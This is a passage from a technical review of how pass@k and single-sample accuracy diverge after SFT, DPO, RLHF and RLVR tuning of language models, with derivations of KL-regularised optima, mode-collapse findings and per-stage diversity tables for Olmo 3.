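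At k = 1,024, CoT-Pass@K measures almost the same thing as the manual checks by Yue and colleagues, which looked for at least one sound solution. On the hard AIME problems, those checks found one in five cases for the base model and in four for the tuned model, so they did not show the advantage that Wen and colleagues report. However, the two groups used different models, and Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a handful of problems. A larger set of solutions, graded by people who did not know which model wrote each one, would be much better evidence than either study.

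This objection applies to single-sample accuracy as well as pass@k. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training themselves, success rates on the easier training problems clustered near 100% after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning. Any score based only on final answers will include such cases, whether it uses one sample or a thousand.

### A correct answer that nobody can pick out

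Even a sound solution is of little use to someone who can't tell it from the wrong ones. The pianist in the earlier comparison can hear when she has got through the passage, but a person with 10,000 solutions to a mathematics problem usually has no such signal.

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of selecting an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples on MATH: a majority vote, a reward model that picked the highest-scoring solution, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. All three stopped improving at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose to nearly 100% while the accuracy of the selected answers barely improved, so the gap between the two grew from about 42 points to 57.

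A majority vote will miss a correct answer that turns up only a few times in 10,000 samples, because that answer will not be the most common one. A scoring model can miss it too, because it has to rank the correct solution above every wrong one. Suppose a model ranks a correct solution above any given wrong one 99% of the time, and that these comparisons are independent. With one correct solution among 100, it would pick the correct one about 37% of the time. With one among 10,000, its chance would be practically zero. Most of the extra problems solved only with large sample budgets have very few correct solutions among many wrong ones.

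Defenders of pass@k can answer that this is a limitation of the selector, not of the model that wrote the solutions. When Lean or a good set of unit tests checks the solutions, higher coverage directly improves performance. Brown and colleagues also argue that the reasoning in the solutions they read was mostly sound, which a better checker could make use of. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness.

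That answer seems right about latent capability. A developer who knows the answers to the training problems can pick out the rare successes and reinforce them, even if a later user could not. But it doesn't establish what the model can do for that user. On MATH, someone relying on these selection methods would have had correct answers to about 41% of the problems, even as coverage approached 100%.

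### Requiring more than one success

One way to give rare successes less weight is to require a minimum share of correct samples. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems whose success rate p is at least τ. At τ = 0.2, for example, a problem counts only if at least a fifth of the model's answers to it are correct.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

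pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

A single problem with success rate p counts at every threshold τ up to p. Integrating the weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is that problem's pass@k. Averaging over problems gives the formula.

At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight. At k = 100, thresholds below 0.05 have 99.4% of the weight, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model solves each problem at least now and then.

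Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a related measure, G-Pass@k, in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* It is the probability that at least a share τ of k samples is correct. With 16 samples and τ = 0.75, a model needs at least 12 correct answers. When τ is close to zero, one correct answer is enough and the measure becomes pass@k. When τ = 1, every sample must be correct and it becomes pass^k.

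*Beyond Pass@k* illustrates the difference with two imaginary models. Model C has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem, while Model D always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Pass@16 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Cover@0.2 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.75 | 0.038 | 0.500 |
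| G-Pass@16, τ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Model C has the higher pass@k at every k above 1. Model D is ahead when a problem counts as solved only if more than half of the answers are correct, which the pass@k curves alone don't show.

Real models can also change rank as τ, the required share of correct samples, rises. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran several 2024 models 48 times on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems. At τ = 0.5, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 47.3% and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 scored 39.4%. At τ = 0.75, the scores were 39.6% and 37.1%, and when all 16 samples had to be correct, Mistral led by 32.9% to 29.0%. The order also changed on hard problems from MATH, by a very small margin, but not on AIME 2024. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which compares pass@k, pass^k and G-Pass@k, notes that scores generally fall in such tests.

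The ranking of training methods can also depend on the threshold. On a set of integration problems in *Beyond Pass@k*, GRPO led KL-Cov, a variant designed to prevent a collapse in output diversity, by 66.0% to 62.0% at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.8, KL-Cov led by 56.3% to 48.7%. On probability problems unlike those used in training, the untuned model was well ahead of the tuned models on pass@k at large k, but its Cover@τ had already dropped sharply by τ = 0.025.

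Falling short of a high threshold does not refute a claim of latent capability, though, because such a claim does not imply that the model is reliable. To screen out luck, τ only has to be well above the success rate of guessing. Random guesses on AIME succeed at a rate of 0.001, so a threshold of 0.01 would do, with enough samples. In 1,000 attempts at one problem, a random guesser has a 63% chance of at least one success, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of the ten or more needed to reach 1%. With only 100 attempts, a single success would be enough to reach 1%, and the guesser has an almost 10% chance of getting at least one.

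For the probability problems with 30 possible answers, a threshold of τ = 0.01 would be too low, because guessing at random is right 3.3% of the time. No value of τ works for every test, so reporting the whole curve, or at least the guessing rate alongside the score, makes more sense. Cover@τ and G-Pass@k are also computed only from final answers, so they would still credit a model that consistently reached the right number through the same bad argument.

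Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, views pass@k more favorably, but only as a diagnostic, and objects mainly to training models directly on it. Yu argues that a low pass@1 with a high pass@k indicates that the model can produce correct solutions but gives them too little probability. The two scores converge as a model concentrates on one correct solution. At a success rate of 99%, for instance, extra samples can add at most one percentage point.

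The difference between the two scores is therefore informative only alongside the scores themselves, because it is zero or close to zero both when the model always solves a problem and when it never does. A large difference supports Yu's reading only if guessing has been ruled out, since a program that picks AIME answers at random has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,024 of 64%.

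## How tuning can raise single-sample accuracy and lower pass@k

On any one problem, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together, because both 1 − (1 − p)^k and p increase with the success rate p. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this fact to explain why two models' pass@k curves cross only when averaged over many problems. If a tuned model has a higher pass@1 than its starting model but a lower pass@64, its success rate must have fallen on at least one problem.

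Suppose tuning raises a model's success rate on one problem from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0.002. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.476, while average pass@128 falls from 0.96 to 0.61. The gain on the easier problem adds nothing to pass@128, because the model already solved that problem almost every time it had 128 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the results of Yue and colleagues to RLVR pushing the success rate on some problems toward certainty while inadvertently lowering it on others.

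Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, turn the idea into a formula. If m is the average success rate over the problems and v is its variance, then for k of 2 or more

pass@k ≤ 1 − ((1 − m)² + v)^(k/2).

More variation between problems therefore lowers the ceiling on pass@k, even if the average stays the same. But the ceiling can be well above the true value. For Model B in the earlier ten-problem example, the ceiling at k = 4 is 0.82, while the actual pass@4 is 0.60. So a lower ceiling doesn't prove that pass@k has fallen, and the formula doesn't explain why tuning would make any problem harder.

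### The best result that training could reach

For a single prompt, the earlier training objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the starting model and r(y) for the reward of answer y, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now define a new distribution,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

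where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into the sum gives

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero if π and π\* are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the unique best solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves this standard result in a similar way.

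The new probability of an answer is thus proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). For any two answers, Z cancels out:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β).

Because β is usually small, dividing by it turns modest differences in reward into very large differences in probability. If β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, tuning multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 148. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a β of 0.001, which it describes as common. There, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10^43.

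### If the reward is correctness

With RLVR's rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and leaves the weight of every wrong answer unchanged. Correct answers had a total probability of p before training, so the new success rate is

p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

The denominator is a weighted average of 1 and e^(1/β), so it can't exceed e^(1/β). The new success rate is therefore never below p.

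With β = 0.5, a success rate of 5% rises to 28%. With β = 0.1, a success rate of 0.1% rises to 96%. Dymetman shows that a smaller β always gives a higher success rate, and that the β needed to reach a given rate depends heavily on the starting model. Reaching 90% takes a β of about 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and twice that if it starts at 50%.

At this optimum, the success rate on every problem is at least as high as before tuning, so pass@k cannot fall for any k, either on a single problem or on average over a test set. A fall in pass@k after RLVR must therefore have a cause other than the reward and the KL penalty as written.

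The guarantee holds only if the reward matches correctness exactly and training reaches the optimum on every prompt, including test problems the model never trained on. Real tuning can violate either condition.

### If the reward is what judges prefer

RLHF breaks the link with correctness first, because its reward model predicts which answers people like. The usual way to turn preferences into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

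probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If judges prefer y₁ to y₂ 60% of the time, then e^(r₁ − r₂) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. At the optimum, tuning has therefore multiplied the odds of y₁ over y₂ by 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, that is 1.5^10, or about 58.

Slocum and colleagues derive this result and note that DPO has the same optimum. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the preference ratio to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of judges prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before training, the optimal model at β = 0.1 produces that answer 99.9999% of the time.

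They imagine a hard geometry problem to show how this can affect problem solving. Among the preferred samples, 60% use classical geometric arguments and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will solve this problem. A model tuned on these preferences might try the classical approach every time and never succeed.

A numerical example shows how the two scores can diverge. Suppose a model can try two routes on any problem in a test set. Route A solves 60% of the problems and route B solves the other 40%. Before tuning, the model takes route A with probability 0.7 and route B with probability 0.3, and it always answers correctly when it takes the route that solves the problem. On every problem, judges prefer an answer that uses route A over one that uses route B 60% of the time.

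Before tuning, the odds of route A over route B are 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3. Tuning to the optimum with β = 0.1 multiplies them by 58, to about 135. The tuned model takes route A with probability 0.993 and route B with probability 0.007.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before tuning | Pass@k after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.612 |
| 16 | 0.999 | 0.645 |
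| 64 | 1.000 | 0.751 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Tuning raises pass@1 because the model takes the more useful route more often, but it lowers pass@64 because the model hardly ever takes route B. A problem that needs route B used to take two attempts for an even chance of success, and now takes 94.

The tuned model's score with 1,000 attempts shows that it can still use route B, but this depends on β. With β = 0.01, the probability of taking route B would be about 10^−18, and no feasible number of samples would include it. With β = 1, the probability would drop only from 0.30 to 0.22, pass@1 would rise slightly to 0.556, and pass@64 would stay at practically 1.

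In this example, tuning raises pass@1 and lowers pass@64 only if the judges favour the route that works more often. If they preferred route B by 60 to 40, both scores would fall, pass@1 to 0.41 and pass@64 to 0.95.

If the judges instead look at correctness rather than the route, and pick the correct answer 60% of the time on every problem, their preference is no stronger than before, but the same amplification raises pass@1 to 0.98 and leaves pass@64 at practically 1. Pass@64 fell in the original example because the judges favoured the same approach on every problem, including those where the less popular approach is the right one.

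Slocum and colleagues see some use in amplifying the majority's preferences. In HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, a model that follows the majority more closely than the raters did would filter out some of their mistakes.

The two-route model is much simpler than a language model, which can mix approaches and make mistakes along the way. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, while real training may stop well short of it. The two-route model shows that preference tuning can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k even if everything works as intended, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how large the effect is.

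### Losing variety among correct answers

RLVR rewards correctness directly, so judges' tastes cannot explain a fall in pass@k after this kind of training. A common explanation is that training makes the model settle on one way of answering. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the training objective itself leads to this result. The abstract of the 2026 conference version makes the strong claim that the objective causes diversity to collapse whichever training algorithm is used.

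They argue that if rewards differ even slightly, a small β puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answers, as the formula for the optimum implies. If correct answers all earn the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. A correct solution that was 15 times as likely as another before training is still 15 times as likely afterwards.

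In the second part, "collapse" means a lack of diversity, and GX-Chen and colleagues count a model as diverse only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. Suppose the starting model gives one correct solution to a problem a probability of 0.15 and another a probability of 0.01. At the optimum with β = 0.1, these rise to about 0.94 and 0.06. The second solution is six times as likely as before, but it is still much rarer than the first, so the model doesn't count as diverse. With equal rewards, then, the optimum preserves the starting model's variety among correct answers but doesn't make their probabilities more even.

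Actual training can reduce the variety of a model's outputs more than the optimum would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to print either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. They ran ordinary training with several values of β and several random seeds, and all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so the training process itself must have contributed to the loss of variety.

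Dang and colleagues prove that this can happen in a bandit, a much simpler setting where the model only chooses among a fixed set of options. Several good options each earn a reward of 1, and one bad option earns 0. The proof covers GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes each sampled choice more likely in proportion to its reward. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough training steps, both algorithms end up putting all the probability on a single good option.

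When one good option is slightly more likely than another by chance, training widens the gap. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that the average push an option receives equals its probability times the amount by which its reward beats the average. Suppose two good options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and each earn a reward of 1, while a bad option has a probability of 0.2 and earns 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each good option beats it by 0.2. Their pushes are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more likely option gets further ahead even though both earn the same reward.

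Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty merely counteracts this tendency and needs careful tuning. Dang and colleagues have a more favourable result, at least for REINFORCE. If training with the penalty converges, the good options keep their initial proportions.

But keeping the starting proportions cannot restore variety the model has already lost. In the bandit, REINFORCE and GRPO without the penalty destroy variety among the good options, and REINFORCE with the penalty at best preserves it. This could matter if SFT has already reduced the variety of the model's answers. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that pass@k fell quickly during SFT on reasoning tasks and did not recover with reinforcement learning.

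The results without a penalty are relevant to current practice because developers now tend to use a small fixed β, and many RLVR recipes leave out the KL term altogether, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. Dymetman points out that without the KL term, the objective doesn't favor keeping more than one correct answer, because a model that always writes the same correct solution gets the same reward as one that varies its correct solutions.

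But none of this lowers pass@k on the problem in question. Pass@k depends on the total probability of all correct answers, not on how many distinct answers share it. If a model starts with three correct solutions at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, its success rate is 0.4. If training leaves only one of them, with a probability of 0.95, pass@k is higher at every k. In the bandit, the bad option disappears, so the success rate approaches 1. When the task was to print 1 or 2, most runs reached a reward close to 1 while losing nearly all their variety.

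Dymetman offers an explanation that has the same problem. A real model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and may end up with a much narrower one that also scores well. Dymetman demonstrates this with a model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and succeeds if the first and last match. The last digit can depend only on the middle one, so the model can reliably match the first digit only by restricting what it writes.

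The starting model in this toy example succeeds about 35% of the time. After training with β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and with β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman also found that the same kind of model could represent a distribution with much more of the variety, but that distribution succeeded only about 39% of the time.

Dymetman offers this to explain why RLVR can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. But on the toy task the success rate rises to nearly 1, so pass@k rises too. Although an example with one task can show a loss of variety, pass@1 and pass@k can't move in opposite directions on it.

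Losing variety can do harm if a habit learned on some problems carries over to others. Suppose both routes from the earlier example work on every training problem, apart from occasional slips. RLVR without a KL penalty could then make the model settle on route A, and its training scores would only improve. But if the model also takes route A on new problems, it will fail on those that need route B. This carry-over seems likely, since developers train models on one set of problems in order to change how they handle others.

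Settling on one answer is also risky when the model gets no feedback on whether that answer is right. Dang and colleagues saw signs of this when they used SFT to train Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. As SFT went on, the average success rate rose, but the rates on individual problems moved toward 0 or 1. The samples for each problem increasingly gave the same answer and followed the same reasoning, so extra attempts rarely helped when that answer was wrong.

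The same thing happened when Dang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to sort points into two groups. After it had separated the training points, further training kept making it more confident. Its success rates on test points moved toward 0 and 1, and pass@k fell while pass@1 kept improving. Overconfidence outside the training data can therefore make the two scores diverge even without preference judges or reinforcement learning.

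### Problems that training never samples correctly

The optimum is calculated over every possible answer, but a training run learns only from the answers it samples. For a problem with a success rate of 0.005, the optimum at β = 0.1 would raise the rate to 0.99, but 92% of groups of 16 sampled answers will contain no correct one.

If all 16 answers that GRPO samples for a problem are wrong, each one's reward equals the group average, so the reward produces no update from them. The model's success rate on that problem still changes, because training on other problems updates the same network and can make it better or worse at this one. If the model gets worse, it produces even fewer correct answers that could reverse the decline.

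*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) calls the harmful version of this effect negative interference. It measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions that the base model had written for other problems, and this probability fell during RLVR. Over the same period, average accuracy rose and pass@256 tended to fall across four test benchmarks. The paper concludes that interference probably caused the fall in pass@256. The trends fit that explanation, but a correlation within the same training run cannot establish it.

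Changing the training problems is a better test. *POPE* (2026) reports that progress on a hard problem stalled when training also included an unrelated easy one. The model improved mainly on the easy problem, which supplied plenty of reward. This shows how a model can stop improving on a hard problem, but not that it gets worse at it.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* comes closer to showing an actual loss. It compared 512 steps of training on easy problems, on hard problems and on the full set. Training on easy problems lowered pass@128, while training on hard ones raised it. But prolonged training on hard problems lowered pass@1, because the model began to forget easy ones. Learning easy problems and learning hard ones therefore seem to interfere with each other, and which score falls depends partly on which problems the reward comes from.

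A falling pass@k can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) counted the problems that a model gained and lost during RLVR, treating a problem as solvable if at least one of 256 samples was correct. The model became able to solve some new problems but lost others that it could solve at the start. Some problems that became solvable by the second pass over the training data were no longer solvable by the twentieth. If a model could solve 80 of 100 problems, then gained 5 and lost 9, its pass@256 would fall from 80% to 76%, and the score alone would not reveal the 5 gains.

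Some of this turnover is bound to be chance. A model with a success rate of 0.005 on a problem has a 28% chance of missing it in 256 attempts. An unchanged model would therefore appear to lose some rarely solved problems and gain others. A second batch of 256 samples from the same checkpoint would show how much turnover to expect from chance alone. But chance should produce gains as well as losses, so it cannot easily explain a large net fall.

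### Where the probability goes in DPO

DPO shares RLHF's ideal optimum, but its loss can lead training elsewhere. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, its loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training tries to make this loss small.

If many judges compare the same two answers and split 60 to 40, the loss is lowest at the 58-fold change derived above for β = 0.1. If a pair appears only once in the dataset, with a single verdict, the recorded preference is in effect 100 to 0, and widening the gap between the two answers always reduces the loss. β then does not limit how far the model can move, and the result depends on when training stops and on what the model learns from other pairs.

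The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, not on how probable either answer is. Suppose the preferred answer falls from a probability of 0.4 to 0.2, while the rejected one falls from 0.2 to 0.01. The loss decreases, because the preferred answer was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now 20 times as likely. But the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 0.4 to 0.79, and the pair gives no information about whether those answers are good.

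Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They first studied it in the simplest case they could construct, a single prompt with one-token answers. They trained three small models with SFT on the preferred tokens, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The probability of the preferred token dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96 during DPO training.

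Some of these shifts were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Other shifts reversed the meaning. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

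The effect also appeared with full-length answers. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

They trace the problem to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations in the model, so that lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers that of the preferred one. To test this, they removed the pairs whose representations overlapped most. Training on the remaining pairs no longer made the model less likely to refuse, which is good evidence that the similar pairs were responsible.

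Razin and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so the link between displacement and pass@k is an inference. A correct and an incorrect solution to the same mathematics problem often share most of their steps, and a model may well represent them similarly. Lowering the probability of the incorrect solution could then lower the probability of the correct one too. The success rate on that problem doesn't change if the lost probability goes to another correct solution, but it falls if the probability goes to wrong answers. A fall from 0.2 to 0.02 would reduce pass@64 from almost 1 to 0.73.

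Pass@1 also falls on that problem. For pass@1 to rise over a whole test set while displacement lowers pass@k, DPO would also have to make the model more accurate on other problems, mostly ones it could already solve within k attempts.

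## What the evidence from preference tuning shows

The two-route example shows how preference tuning could raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Testing whether it does requires separating its effects from those of the SFT that usually comes before it and the RLVR that often follows. Separating out SFT is especially important because researchers saw the two scores diverge during SFT two years before DPO existed.

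### SFT can separate the scores on its own

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that many later studies use. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model for 100 epochs (passes over the data) on the set's 7,500 training problems. The share of test problems the model solved with one greedy answer rose for almost all of training, but the share it solved within 100 guesses peaked in the first few epochs and then fell.

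Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. A model trained repeatedly on the same solutions assigns too much probability to its top predictions, so its 100 guesses cover fewer possible solutions. The researchers needed varied attempts to train a verifier, a second network that scores solutions. They therefore stopped after two epochs when fine-tuning the model that generated the attempts, although more training would have improved its single answers.

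There were no preferences or rewards in this experiment. The model only learned to imitate worked solutions.

Dang and colleagues saw the same thing in newer models. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. Pass@1 went on improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. For Qwen, they compared the best result from any checkpoint with the result from the last one:

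| Attempts per problem (k) | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.565 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.666 | 0.648 |
| 8 | 0.760 | 0.737 |

(Another table in the paper lists almost the same figures for the best checkpoint, but under Gemma.) A loss of about two points is modest, but it would probably be larger at higher k.

They also estimated how many problems the model would solve if its eight attempts were its eight most probable distinct answers. The last checkpoint would solve 87.8%, compared with 73.7% for eight ordinary samples. On many problems, then, the correct answer was still among the model's eight most probable, but ordinary sampling missed it because the samples repeated other answers. Repetition explains only part of the decline. Without repeats, the best checkpoint would have solved 90.1%, so on some problems the correct answer had dropped out of the top eight by the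 last checkpoint.

SFT doesn't always have this effect. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and coding, pass@16 and pass@32 on AIME 2024 eventually improved more slowly but did not fall. The training data was much more varied, and training made only five passes over it. The test was also harder and had only 30 problems, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

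All these comparisons are between earlier and later points in SFT. They show that too much SFT can lower a model's pass@k, but not that it falls below the base model's.

### How much diversity each stage removes

Studies of preference tuning have mostly measured output diversity, not pass@k. An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), examined each stage of an RLHF pipeline. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only with SFT, but their outputs were less diverse, both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. Only variety among answers to the same prompt can help pass@k directly. But a model whose answers to unrelated prompts grow more alike may be using the same approach on different problems, which is how the model in the two-route example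 stopped solving problems that needed the less popular route.

It is unclear which stage of fine-tuning contributes most to the loss of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based tuning have different effects, depending on whether one measures the spread of the model's next-token predictions or the variety of the texts it produces.

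In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made the most detailed attempt to separate the effects of the training stages. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. Two of its versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, but with different data.

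Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million worked examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct answers directly. Its SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO used roughly 200,000 pairs for Think and 260,000 for Instruct. Instruct's pairs included longer conversations and some pairs that a GPT model had judged.

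Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to summaries and stories. To measure diversity, they used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between answers over all 120 pairs. A score of 0 means that all the answers have practically the same meaning. The base model averaged 0.32, while the finished Think and Instruct models averaged 0.12 and 0.11.

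The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

SFT accounted for most of the loss of diversity in both versions. DPO had little effect on Think but a substantial effect on Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues argue that SFT left Think with so little diversity that DPO could hardly remove any more. That can only be part of the reason, because Think still had 38% of its diversity when DPO began and lost only about a tenth of that, whereas Instruct had 62% and lost more than a third. The two versions were also trained on different preference pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model's state from the effect of the data.

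Instruct's −38 is a net figure that includes a partial recovery. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of SFT restored about 24 points. Lost diversity can therefore sometimes be recovered, and broader examples may help. Six other Olmo models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO, and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

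Whether tuning reduces diversity depends on how diversity is measured. During tuning, the diversity of wording in Think's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Scores for meaning can miss similarities too. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories can converge on the same emotional arc and type of opening even after tuning designed to preserve diversity, and argues that the usual scores capture only surface variety.

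### Scores before and after DPO

If lost diversity meant lost pass@k, Instruct's DPO stage should have lowered pass@16 on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues report scores for eight tasks with checkable answers, including these:

- MATH-Algebra and MATH-Geometry, two parts of the MATH set
- TruthfulQA, questions about which many people hold false beliefs
- MBPP, short Python programming problems
- CRUXEval, which asks what a given piece of Python code will output
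- IFEval, instructions that a program can check, such as limits on format

The table compares the Instruct model's scores, in percent, just before and after DPO. The one-answer score is pass@1 for HumanEval and MBPP. For the other tasks, it is the accuracy of a single answer per problem, which the paper describes as greedy.

| Task | Change in diversity (% of base) | One answer, before | One answer, after | Pass@16, before | Pass@16, after |
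|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +21 | 73 | 77 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| HumanEval | −4 | 63.4 | 73.3 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| CRUXEval | −63 | 32.4 | 32.9 | 73.6 | 84.5 |
| MBPP | −13 | 32.3 | 32.9 | 54.8 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | −5 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| MATH-Algebra | −42 | 56.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA | −48 | 9.4 | 8.2 | 24.0 | 20.8 |
| MATH-Geometry | −42 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 61.0 | 54.9 |

MBPP is the only benchmark where the one-answer score rose and pass@16 fell. Both scores rose on GSM8K, HumanEval and CRUXEval, and both fell on the two MATH tasks and TruthfulQA. On IFEval, the one-answer score didn't change and pass@16 fell by a point.

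Even the MBPP result is weak. The curves cross between k = 5 and k = 10, but the drop at k = 16 is six problems out of 500. With only 16 samples per problem, pass@16 is noisy. A problem with a 4% success rate has about an even chance of being solved in 16 attempts. If 30 of the 500 problems had that success rate for both checkpoints, luck alone would typically shift the difference between them by about four problems.

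The fall in pass@16 on MATH-Geometry, about 29 problems out of 479, is much harder to dismiss as noise. Noise would be greatest if both checkpoints had a 50% chance of solving each problem, and even then a typical chance difference would be about 15 problems. DPO very likely did lower pass@16 here, but it also lowered the one-answer score. This fits likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of correct solutions that resemble the rejected ones, though nobody has tested whether displacement caused this drop.

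DPO helped even less in the Think version. Single-sample accuracy and pass@16 both fell on MATH-Algebra, TruthfulQA, HumanEval, MBPP, IFEval and CRUXEval. On GSM8K, single-sample accuracy dropped from 92% to 85%. On MATH-Geometry, it stayed at about 50%, while pass@16 rose from 59.5% to 61.6%. None of these tasks shows the expected pattern of higher single-sample accuracy and lower pass@16.

However, DPO did make the models' answers more appealing to a judge, as intended. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the models' answers to general instructions with those of the base model. DPO raised the share of comparisons that Instruct won from 48.7% to 73.9%, and Think's share from 84.3% to 95.2%. Correctness sometimes improved and sometimes fell. On half of the tasks in the Instruct table, DPO did not improve the one-answer score.

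RLVR can then mask the losses from DPO. On MATH-Geometry, it raised Instruct's single-sample accuracy from 23.0% to 42.6% and its pass@16 from 54.9% to 63.3%, both above their pre-DPO levels. Someone who compared only the finished model with its SFT checkpoint would see gains on both measures and miss the drop after DPO.

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

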